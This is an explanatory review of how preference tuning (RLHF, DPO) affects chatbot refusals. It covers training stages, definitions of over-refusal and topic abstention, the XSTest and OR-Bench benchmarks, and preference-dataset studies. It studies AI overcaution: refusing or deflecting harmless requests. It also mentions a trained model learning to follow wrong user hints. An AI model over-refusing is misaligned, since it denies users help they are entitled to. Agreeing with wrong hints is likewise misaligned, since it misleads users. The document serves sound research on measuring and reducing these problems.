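# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback teach language models to refuse and avoid topics?

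## Preference tuning and what counts as a refusal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and most chatbot developers have since adopted it or a similar method. When a chatbot declines a harmless request or avoids a subject, people often attribute this to RLHF.

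It is hard to establish whether they are right, partly because people use the term "RLHF" loosely. Strictly, RLHF is one step among several, but the term often covers everything a developer does to a model after the first long stage of training on text. A refusal blamed on "RLHF" may therefore come from training on example answers, from a hidden instruction (the system prompt) or from a separate filter. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has trained many openly released models, recalls that several chat models of 2023 were said to have "too much RLHF" because they refused requests containing words like "kill", even in a question about killing a Linux process. Lambert considers the label inaccurate, attributing the balance between safety and other abilities to the developer's guidelines for training data, and additional refusals to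 system prompts and filters. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than an experimental result, but an experiment would have to separate the causes Lambert lists.

### The stages of training

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy. The model can learn to refuse at this stage, because people on the web decline requests and recent web text includes replies from earlier chatbots. A developer can also remove material on a subject from the training text, which leaves the model with less to say about it regardless of later training.

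Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model practises the same prediction task on example conversations, but only its errors on the answers count. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using a team of 40 contractors to label the data and an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of a good answer. The open model Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them written by other models. SFT is the most direct way for a model to learn to refuse. If the example answer to a question about weapons is an apology, the model learns to apologise, and if another model wrote the examples, the new model can learn its refusals too. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) searched public SFT and preference datasets for refusals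 and labelled more than 8,600 instances.

Preference tuning is any training on judgements of which of two answers is better. It includes RLHF and a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO). An example in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model one answer to copy, while a comparison also gives it an answer to avoid. Preference tuning makes a model refuse more often if raters, the people who choose between the answers, tend to prefer refusals, and less often if they tend to reject them.

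Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the raters. The check might compare the final answer to a math problem with the known result. A refusal fails such a check, so training on these tasks should discourage refusal, but the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is harmful. Developers do mix this training with preference training, however. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences.

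Refusals can also come from two sources outside the trained model. One is the system prompt, which the developer places before the conversation and the user normally does not see. The other is a filter, a separate program that screens the user's message or the model's answer. If the filter blocks either one, the user sees a refusal that the chat model did not write. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that classify a message before the chat model produces anything, and others that score an answer token by token and can stop it midway.

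A written policy takes effect through the people and programs that apply it, not as a separate stage. Contractors consult it when they write demonstrations, raters when they choose between responses, and engineers when they build a filter.

The order of the stages varies as well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fine-tuned its 2022 assistant using only reinforcement learning and "context distillation", a step that makes a model behave as if a fixed prompt stood before every conversation. Anthropic used no demonstrations of good answers. DeepSeek R1 alternated between supervised and reinforcement stages. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and several laboratories train specialist versions separately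 and then merge them; Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew on nine. Testing only the finished model is unlikely to show which stage a refusal came from. Tracing it requires copies of the model saved between stages, or a training run in which one stage varies and the rest stay fixed.

### How a comparison is collected and used

The procedure of Bai and colleagues is typical of early practice. A rater wrote the model a message, which could be any task or question that text can handle. The rater then saw two answers, from the same model or from two versions of it, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that answer, and the cycle repeated about four times in a typical conversation. For a second dataset, raters worked as "red-teamers", trying to provoke bad behaviour by asking for help with harmful plans or drawing out toxic language, and picked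 the *more harmful* answer. The training data for harmlessness therefore treats the answer the rater passed over as the better one, so if one answer complied and the other refused, the refusal is marked as better.

Anthropic gave its raters little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" mean and let them use their own intuitions. Raters also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Commercial practice has since become more prescriptive. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes detailed instruction documents, covering many corner cases and priorities, that the buyer and supplier of the data agree on in advance. Models now supply many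 of the judgements too, but the leading developers do not disclose what proportion.

A comparison ranks only the answers shown to the rater. Both may be bad, as Lambert points out, but the rater still picks the better one. If both are refusals, the rater can favour a politer refusal over a curt one, but the comparison includes no example of simply answering. Developers also prefer to sample the two answers from the model they are about to train, or from a close relative, so a refusal can win or lose a comparison only where that model already refuses some of the time.

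RLHF uses the comparisons in two steps. First the developer trains a reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model, to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a different output. Then the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The raters never see most of the answers that shape the final model, so the reward model has to extrapolate from their choices and can get it wrong. Ouyang and colleagues state that the result reflects the preferences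 of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than any broader set of human values.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of answers, without a reward model or newly generated answers. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The raters' preferences about refusals therefore train the chat model directly.

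### Refusal and its neighbours

A refusal is an answer that declines the central request, openly or in effect. Von Recum and colleagues define it more formally as a function of the system prompt, the user's messages and the output, with the value 1 or 0. Because people disagree about what counts as a refusal, they classify an output as one when the share of annotators who call it a refusal reaches a threshold τ. If two of four annotators call an output a refusal, it counts as one at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.75. They also separate whether an answer is a refusal from whether the model should have refused, two questions that critics of chatbots often merge.

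Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that is harmless under the policy that governs the model, and the term has no fixed meaning without such a policy. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls much the same thing "exaggerated safety".

A deflection is an answer that does not openly decline the request but provides nothing the user asked for. Researchers disagree about whether deflections count as refusals. Röttger and colleagues count an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, instead classifies answers that ignore or reframe the question as failures to follow instructions. Topic abstention is refusal or deflection triggered by the subject of a question, regardless of how harmful the particular request is.

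Capability abstention is declining a request because the model lacks the knowledge or ability to fulfil it. Von Recum and colleagues make a similar distinction by dividing their 16 categories of refusal into "should not" and "cannot". The "cannot" categories cover missing modalities (a text model cannot draw), missing skills, invalid premises and missing information, such as events after the training data end. The two groups overlap. A text-only model that turns down a request for a gory image could give either reason, and the stock phrase "I can't help with that" fits both.

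Some examples show how the terms work.

A model refuses when, for example, it declines to write a message that would help a user trick an elderly neighbour into revealing a bank password. This refusal is correct under almost any developer's policy.

Suppose a user asks what happened on the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native American peoples in the 1830s, and the model replies that it cannot discuss violence against ethnic groups. The reply is both a refusal and an over-refusal. It also suggests topic abstention, but one answer cannot prove that. A tester would need to compare the model's answers to several harmless questions on the same subject with its answers to similar questions on other subjects.

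Another user describes a rash that began after a new medicine and asks which symptoms call for emergency care. The model only recommends seeing a doctor, which is deflection. If it had listed the symptoms first, the same recommendation would have been a caution added to a proper answer.

Suppose a user asks a model who won last week's election, and it replies that its training data end earlier. This is normally capability abstention. But if the model has a working web search and uses it to look up last week's football results, the training cutoff is not the real reason it didn't answer, and the reply is topic abstention.

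An answer that balances both sides is a borderline case. For example, a user asks whether the state should ban abortion, and the model sets out the main arguments on each side without giving a verdict. *Know Your Limits* counts giving several perspectives without a stated preference as a form of abstention. Under the definition used here, whether the answer is a refusal depends on the request. It fulfils a request for the arguments but declines a request for the model's own opinion, however informative it is. "Should the state ban it?" falls between these two requests, so reasonable annotators will disagree. Including balanced answers in the refusal rate raises it, so it is better to count them separately.

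Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) concede in *OR-Bench* that refusal is "a false binary", because a model can respond without refusing and still hold back the harmful part.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, one of two sets of test questions that recur in research on over-refusal, is small and handmade. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Each is a one-sentence question in English that resembles an unsafe request. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech such as killing time. In others, the target or setting makes a violent word harmless, as with gutting a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft. The rest ask for definitions, historical facts, or private details of public or fictional figures, or ask why a group faces discrimination when either the group or the discrimination is nonsensical. Another 200 unsafe prompts,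 made by slightly editing the safe ones, identify models that comply with everything.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that passing XSTest does not prove generally good judgement, although failing it reveals a specific weakness. Some prompts are also unrealistic, since few real users ask for James Bond's social security number. The set provides little evidence about topic abstention because most of its prompts test sensitivity to words.

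OR-Bench is much larger and was built mostly with language models. Cui and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, to write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm. The same model rewrote each request as five prompts meant to look dangerous but be harmless. Three other models (versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5) acted as moderators and voted on whether each prompt was safe. For some flagged prompts, a model without safety moderation wrote an answer, and the prompt was included if the moderators found the answer safe. The benchmark has a main set of 80,000 prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a control.

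The moderators sometimes pass toxic prompts as safe. The researchers illustrate the effect with 1,000 candidate prompts, of which 100 are truly toxic. The moderators wrongly pass 16% of the toxic prompts, or 16, and rightly pass 96% of the 900 safe ones, or 864. Toxic prompts then make up 16 of the 880 that pass, about 1.8%. Across 80,000 prompts that would be about 1,450, which is an upper estimate because the researchers put the true starting share below 10%. The share is probably larger in the hard subset, which consists of prompts that at least three leading models rejected, since models are more likely to reject a prompt that really is harmful. Because the hard subset was selected for rejections, a model's refusal rate on it doesn't estimate how often the model refuses ordinary users. The benchmark's definition of "safe" also depends on the judgments of three models, all of which were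 among those later tested. The researchers tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator and dropped it as too conservative, so a developer with a stricter policy could dispute some of the over-refusals that the benchmark assigns to its model.

### Counting refusals

The easiest way to count refusals is to search answers for stock phrases. Röttger and colleagues tried this alongside human labels, counting any answer that opened with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or a variant. The method can both overcount and undercount refusals. GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster counted as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Across all of GPT-4's answers to the safe prompts, phrase matching flagged 13.2% as refusals, while annotators labelled 8.4% as full or partial refusals. A Mistral model with a cautious system prompt, however, often declined unsafe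 requests in words that were not on the list. Phrase matching flagged 67% of its answers to these requests, while annotators labelled 96.5% as full or partial refusals. A list based on one model's usual wording can therefore distort a comparison with another. Howard and colleagues reduce this problem by building a list for each model, adding openings that the standard list missed but a trained classifier recognised as refusals.

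A refusal classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled examples. It can handle unfamiliar wording, but it reproduces the gaps and biases in its training data. When von Recum and colleagues built one to sort refusals by reason, they left out refusals instructed by a system prompt, because public datasets contain so few. For most of the hand-labelled data, GPT-4o proposed a category and one person checked it, which may have biased the labels towards GPT-4o's choices. For a subset of 500 items, four people labelled each one without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions or one another's labels.

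A general-purpose model can also judge answers using written definitions. It needs no phrase list and no training for the task, but it has trouble with answers that only partly refuse. Röttger and colleagues define a partial refusal as any combination of refusing and complying, such as an answer that warns against killing time at the airport and then suggests ways to do it. In one Llama 2 model's answers to the 250 safe prompts, annotators found 54 partial refusals, while GPT-4 found 14. GPT-4 also refused to classify 11 answers from another model because their content was too extreme. Howard and colleagues reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks by taking the majority verdict of three models, though this doesn't correct errors that all three share. On OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues use phrase matching for the full 80,000 prompts and GPT-4 for the two smaller sets. In samples from two models,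 the methods differed by 2.4% and 1.2%, which is close enough to rank models that are far apart but not to measure small differences between two versions of one model.

Researchers still judge other labelling methods against human labels. Three XSTest authors labelled the answers, with two labellers for each prompt, and agreed in 94% to 98% of cases depending on the model. They had written the definitions themselves, so outsiders with a short instruction sheet would probably agree less. Labelling by hand is also slow, so large audits rarely rely on it alone.

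Every method also requires choosing how randomly the model picks its words. Many tests turn randomness off and record a single answer per prompt. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused with randomness off and drew ten answers to each at a very high level of randomness. Depending on the model, between 15% and 38% of the prompts received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Cui and colleagues tried lower levels of randomness, and the overall refusal rates of two models changed by no more than about two percentage points.

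## How a comparison between two answers raises or lowers refusal

The mathematics of preference tuning predicts how far a set of comparisons should move a model towards or away from refusing. The prediction is exact only under idealised conditions, but it separates the effect of the method from those of the raters' choices and the starting model.

### From choices to rewards

RLHF and DPO both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

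P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, r(x, y) is the reward of answer y, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If raters choose y₁ in a fraction α of comparisons, the reward gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) is ln(α/(1 − α)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A 70% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.85, and 90% to about 2.2.

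The developer trains a reward model by minimising its loss, a measure of error equal to −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) averaged over the dataset.

The formula gives the same gap whether 70% of raters firmly want a refusal and 30% firmly want an answer, or every rater mildly prefers the refusal.

### The objective and its optimum

The reinforcement learning step then looks for a model that scores well without moving far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as:

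maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model and usually the product of SFT. E is an average over prompts and the trained model's own answers. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The developer chooses the positive number β, which sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

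This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the new probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers.

DPO uses the same solution in reverse. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. With y₁ as the chosen answer and y₂ as the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is:

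L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)])

The two models are identical at the start, so every pair begins with a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training then gives the most weight to pairs where it has so far moved the model towards the less preferred answer.

### The odds of refusing

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a compliant answer. Dividing the optimal probability of one by that of the other removes Z(x) and leaves:

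odds of refusing after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(gap/β)

The odds are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying, and the gap is the refusal's reward minus the compliant answer's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the multiplier is (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is now the share of raters who choose the refusal. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove this for both RLHF and DPO when they are perfectly optimized.

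For example, a model that refuses a prompt 1% of the time has odds of refusing of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. If raters choose the refusal 70% of the time, the gap is about 0.85. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,800, the new odds are about 48, and the model refuses 98% of the time. With β at 1, the multiplier is only 2.3, and the refusal rate rises to 2.3%. The table gives further cases.

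| Raters choosing the refusal | β | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | 1% | 98% |
| 70% | 1 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 1% | 7% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 50% | 88% |
| 50% | any | 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 1 | 90% | 79% |

The method can raise or lower refusal, depending on which answer raters prefer. With the same β and the same margin of preference, a model's refusal rate rises from 1% to 98% when raters favour refusal and falls from 90% to 0.2% when they favour compliance.

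Training can also exaggerate raters' preference for refusal. If β is 1 and the starting model refuses half the time, the tuned model refuses exactly as often as raters choose the refusal. With a smaller β, the model can refuse almost every time even if only a modest majority of raters choose the refusal. Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 98% increases the average reward by about 0.82 and the divergence from the starting model by about 4.4. The penalty is β times the divergence. At β = 0.1 it is only 0.44, less than the gain in reward, so training favors the change. At β = 1 the penalty is 4.4, far more than the gain.

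The final refusal rate also depends on how often the reference model refuses. If it refuses once in a million answers, a multiplier of 4,800 raises the rate to only about 0.5%, and if it never refuses, the multiplier has no effect.

### Why refusal may still have an advantage

A stock refusal may be easier to learn than a good answer, even though the formula favors neither. "I can't help with that" fits almost any prompt, so comparisons on thousands of different prompts can all raise the probability of the same few words. A helpful answer about storing bleach shares little text with one about sharpening knives, so learning to write the first helps the model less with the second.

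Where raters reward harmlessness, refusals are also likely to get more consistent scores than compliant answers. A compliant answer to a sensitive question may be excellent or may include a detail that raters dislike, while a refusal rarely includes anything harmful.

Suppose that a refusal always earns a reward of 0, while one compliant answer in ten earns 1 and the other nine earn −1. The average compliant answer then earns −0.8, less than a refusal, so early training will tend to make refusals more common. But with β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of complying by about 2,200, because the few good answers gain so much probability. To reach that optimum, the model has to learn what makes an answer good on each kind of prompt. If training stops before it does, the model may keep the refusals it learned early on.

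This argument about the speed of learning is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. It could explain why Anthropic's 2022 assistant became evasive when over-optimised for harmlessness, but so could a preference among raters for evasive answers.

### Pairs that do not differ in refusal

Many comparisons contain two compliant answers, and some contain two refusals. Suppose the reward is the sum of a fixed bonus for refusing, which may be negative, and a score for everything else, such as accuracy and tone. The bonus is absent if both answers comply and cancels if both refuse, so in either case the choice provides no direct information about whether raters want refusals. Even a dataset of a million comparisons could therefore provide little information about refusal if few of them pair a refusal with a compliant answer.

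Lambert describes a theory, called Delta Learning, that the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took the chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family. If the large model declined some kinds of request more often than the small one, training on these pairs would teach a model to refuse those requests, even though no rater had considered whether it should.

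Training can also change how often a model refuses by rewarding something associated with refusal. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a general rule for this. Over one training step, the change in a trait's frequency equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which the step multiplied each answer's probability. Refusals therefore become more common whenever training happens to reinforce them more than other answers. If raters reward politeness and the model's refusals are unusually polite, refusals can become more common even if no rater prefers refusal itself.

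Soubki and colleagues tested the covariance rule on agreement with the user. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Training had reinforced agreement because agreeing often coincided with being correct. Refusal may behave differently, but the rule applies to any trait that can be determined from the prompt and the answer.

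DPO could also raise refusal in another indirect way. It only has to widen the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, and Lambert notes that in practice it often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one more. The lost probability goes to other answers. In principle, some of those could be refusals even if both answers in the pair complied, but researchers don't yet understand well which answers gain.

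### How real training departs from the prediction

The worked example assumes that the training data record what share of raters prefers each answer. Chen and colleagues point out that most datasets contain only one rater's choice per pair, or only the majority's. A single choice looks unanimous, so α equals 1 and the optimal odds are infinite. The model can therefore learn a 70% preference only from many similar prompts, with the refusal winning on about seven in ten, and only if it treats those prompts as similar. Some variants of DPO counter this overfitting by treating a portion of the labels as wrong.

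In RLHF, the reward model can also extrapolate wrongly, for instance by extending a preference for refusing dangerous requests to harmless ones that resemble them. At the optimum, with β at 0.1, an error of 0.85 in the reward gap multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.3 to the tenth power, just as a genuine preference would. In *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert describes the general problem that the reward model's scores keep rising as training continues, while the quality users experience peaks and then declines. A stronger penalty reduces the damage but slows training. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model.

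Training also falls well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the chosen answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On common preference datasets, most of the tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, did so less than 60% of the time. On one dataset that records what share of raters preferred each answer, four tuned models ordered 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after a correction for answer length. Perfect optimisation would have given a median of 73% to 99%, depending on the model and whether the correction was applied.

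The researchers ran DPO on three models of different sizes, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ordered wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order. They used only one dataset for these runs, but their mathematical analysis of why wrong orderings persist applies more widely.

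These results measure which of two particular texts is more probable, not how often the model refuses, so they don't show that DPO fails to change refusal rates. Suppose that every token has a probability of one half. A ten-token refusal then has a probability of about one in a thousand, and any particular 100-token answer about one in 10³⁰. The refusal is far more probable than that answer, but the model may still comply nearly every time because there are so many possible compliant answers. Training can also make refusals much rarer without changing which text in any pair is more probable. Chen and colleagues recognise the effect of length and report results with and without a correction for it, but neither result is a refusal rate.

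Their findings suggest that the starting model has a lasting influence. Whether a tuned model ordered a pair correctly depended largely on whether the reference model already did. When fitting the comparisons more closely moved the model beyond a certain distance from the reference model, its ordering kept improving but the answers it generated got worse. Lambert similarly observes that over-refusal can be hard to remove from a model after extensive preference tuning, and that starting again from the base model is often easier.

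The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how common a behaviour is beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) studies this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The report found that a model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helps to predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that a behaviour's frequency can still change dramatically during reinforcement learning. Combining how common a behaviour was after SFT with how much reward it gained predicted these changes better. The report compared such predictions with the results of 318 training runs.

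In their approximation, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds changes at a rate proportional to its reward advantage times p(1 − p), where p is its current frequency. With the same reward advantage, the log-odds of refusal therefore change about 25 times as fast in a model that refuses half the time as in one that refuses 1% of the time. The change is slower at 1% because the sampled answers seldom include a refusal. If the algorithm draws eight answers per prompt, about 92% of these groups of eight contain no refusal to reinforce or discourage. A model that starts at 1% may still be far from the predicted 98% when training ends.

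## What human raters and reward models do with refusals

The formula for the odds of refusing after tuning includes one number that has to be measured, which is how often raters choose a refusal over an answer. Researchers have estimated it indirectly, some by analysing old comparison datasets and others by asking people to rate refusals. The results depend heavily on who the raters are, their instructions, and the kind of request the model refused.

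### Finding preferences in comparison data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven public preference datasets without deciding in advance which qualities of an answer to look for. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild this difference from a few features. Each dataset got 32 features, about four of which were nonzero for a typical pair. A feature is positive when the first answer has more of some quality, negative when the second has more, and zero when the two don't differ in it.

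At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, the researchers give a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. Another model then applies the proposed description to 300 other pairs. If its judgements do not correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. A regression predicts which answer wins:

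P(first answer wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. The equation includes length because raters often favour longer answers and refusals tend to be short. Without the length term, a dislike of short answers could look like a dislike of refusals.

The researchers report each effect as a change in predicted win rate, which is an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of a feature than the other answer, minus its chance when it has less, with length held constant. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of −31 points for refusing means that the refusal has roughly a 34.5% chance of winning and its rival 65.5%.

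Movva and colleagues also separate measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the two answers in a pair sometimes differ in the relevant quality, and expressed if that difference predicts which answer people choose. PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets, show why this matters for refusal. Both gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, some of which declined where others answered. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers with different values. Its answers differ in qualities such as optimism or concern for the environment, and none of its features is about refusing, so participants' choices are almost no evidence of whether people want refusals.

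The effects are correlations, so raters may be reacting to something that merely accompanies a feature, although a reward model can learn the association either way. The features also explain raters' choices much better in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues measured how far the features and a reward model trained on the same choices each improved on chance. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

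### Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and PRISM

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. HH-RLHF is the public release of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. The table lists the features from Movva and colleagues most directly related to refusal in these two datasets and PRISM. The last column shows the share of pairs in which each feature is active.

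| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in predicted win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate description | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
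| HH-RLHF | Offers apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of substance | −3 | 26% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information in reply to a prompt about abortion | +11 | 4% |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |

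Voters on Chatbot Arena penalize refusal more than any other feature of an answer. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one model correctly refuses a toxic request, the other fulfils it, and the voter almost always picks the second. This suggests that the penalty is not a protest against over-refusal. Several of the examples are requests for sexual or degrading fiction. The voter also made the request, and so has an obvious reason to prefer the model that complied.

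Some voters evidently wanted sexual description itself, so dislike of refusals does not fully explain their votes. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which a language model found an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the dataset, the penalty for avoiding sexual description did not change. The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, which suggests that it covers milder reluctance as well as outright refusal.

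The HH-RLHF raters judged differently from Chatbot Arena voters. Engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points, and so did deflecting or expressing uncertainty. These raters appear to have wanted refusals of some requests and direct answers to others, so a model could not please them just by refusing more. Part of the difference probably comes from the task. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to identify the more harmful answer, while Arena voters choose the one they like better.

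The study also covers PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the preference data for Tülu 3. Fulfilling a harmful request lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF, but fulfilling a request that violates content guidelines raised it by 10 points in the Tülu 3 data. Developers often combine such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

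PRISM provides the best evidence on topic abstention, because its organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Raters favoured substantive information about abortion and neutral discussion of religion, which gained 9 points. They disliked answers that asserted definite opinions, but less than they disliked answers that declined to give any opinion. Answers without substantive information on Israel and Palestine lost 18 points, though this feature appeared in only 2% of pairs. If a model tuned on judgements like these avoided the subject of abortion, its raters' preferences would probably not be the cause.

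PRISM participants ranked up to four answers, and the regression compares only the best with the worst, so the effects are probably larger than they would be between two typical answers. The descriptions also overlap. A neutral tone that avoids partisan language gained 9 points, while a neutral, informational tone that avoids personal opinions lost 8. These may be different qualities that the short descriptions don't distinguish clearly, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

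### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the Arena votes against refusal affect a reward model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, as a reward model on the votes and measured its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers.

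The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original margin of error. Because only the labels changed, this experiment gives stronger evidence than the regression did that the votes caused the problem. The two releases that supplied the votes together held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small fraction of the data had a large effect. However, 46.2% is a poor score, and it measures how a reward model ranks answers, not how often a chatbot refuses.

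The same 1,000 swaps changed the Arena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Developers who want a high rank therefore have a reason to reduce refusals, even if they don't train on the votes.

### Equal refusal rates in HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra's *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) seems to contradict the HH-RLHF findings. They count refusals in about 72% to 73% of both chosen and rejected answers, and conclude that refusal is not a strong factor in which answer people prefer.

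Oprea and Bâra's refusal count is doubtful. They describe their refusal indicator as "binary or probabilistic" but do not explain how they detect a refusal, and a rate above 70% is hard to believe in a dataset where many people were asking for ordinary help. One likely explanation is that they scored whole conversations instead of final answers. The sample they print shows full dialogues for both the chosen and rejected versions, and their average "response" is about 950 characters long. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical up to the last answer. If an earlier turn contained "I'm sorry" or "I can't", a detector would count it once as chosen and once as rejected, which would raise both rates and bring them closer together.

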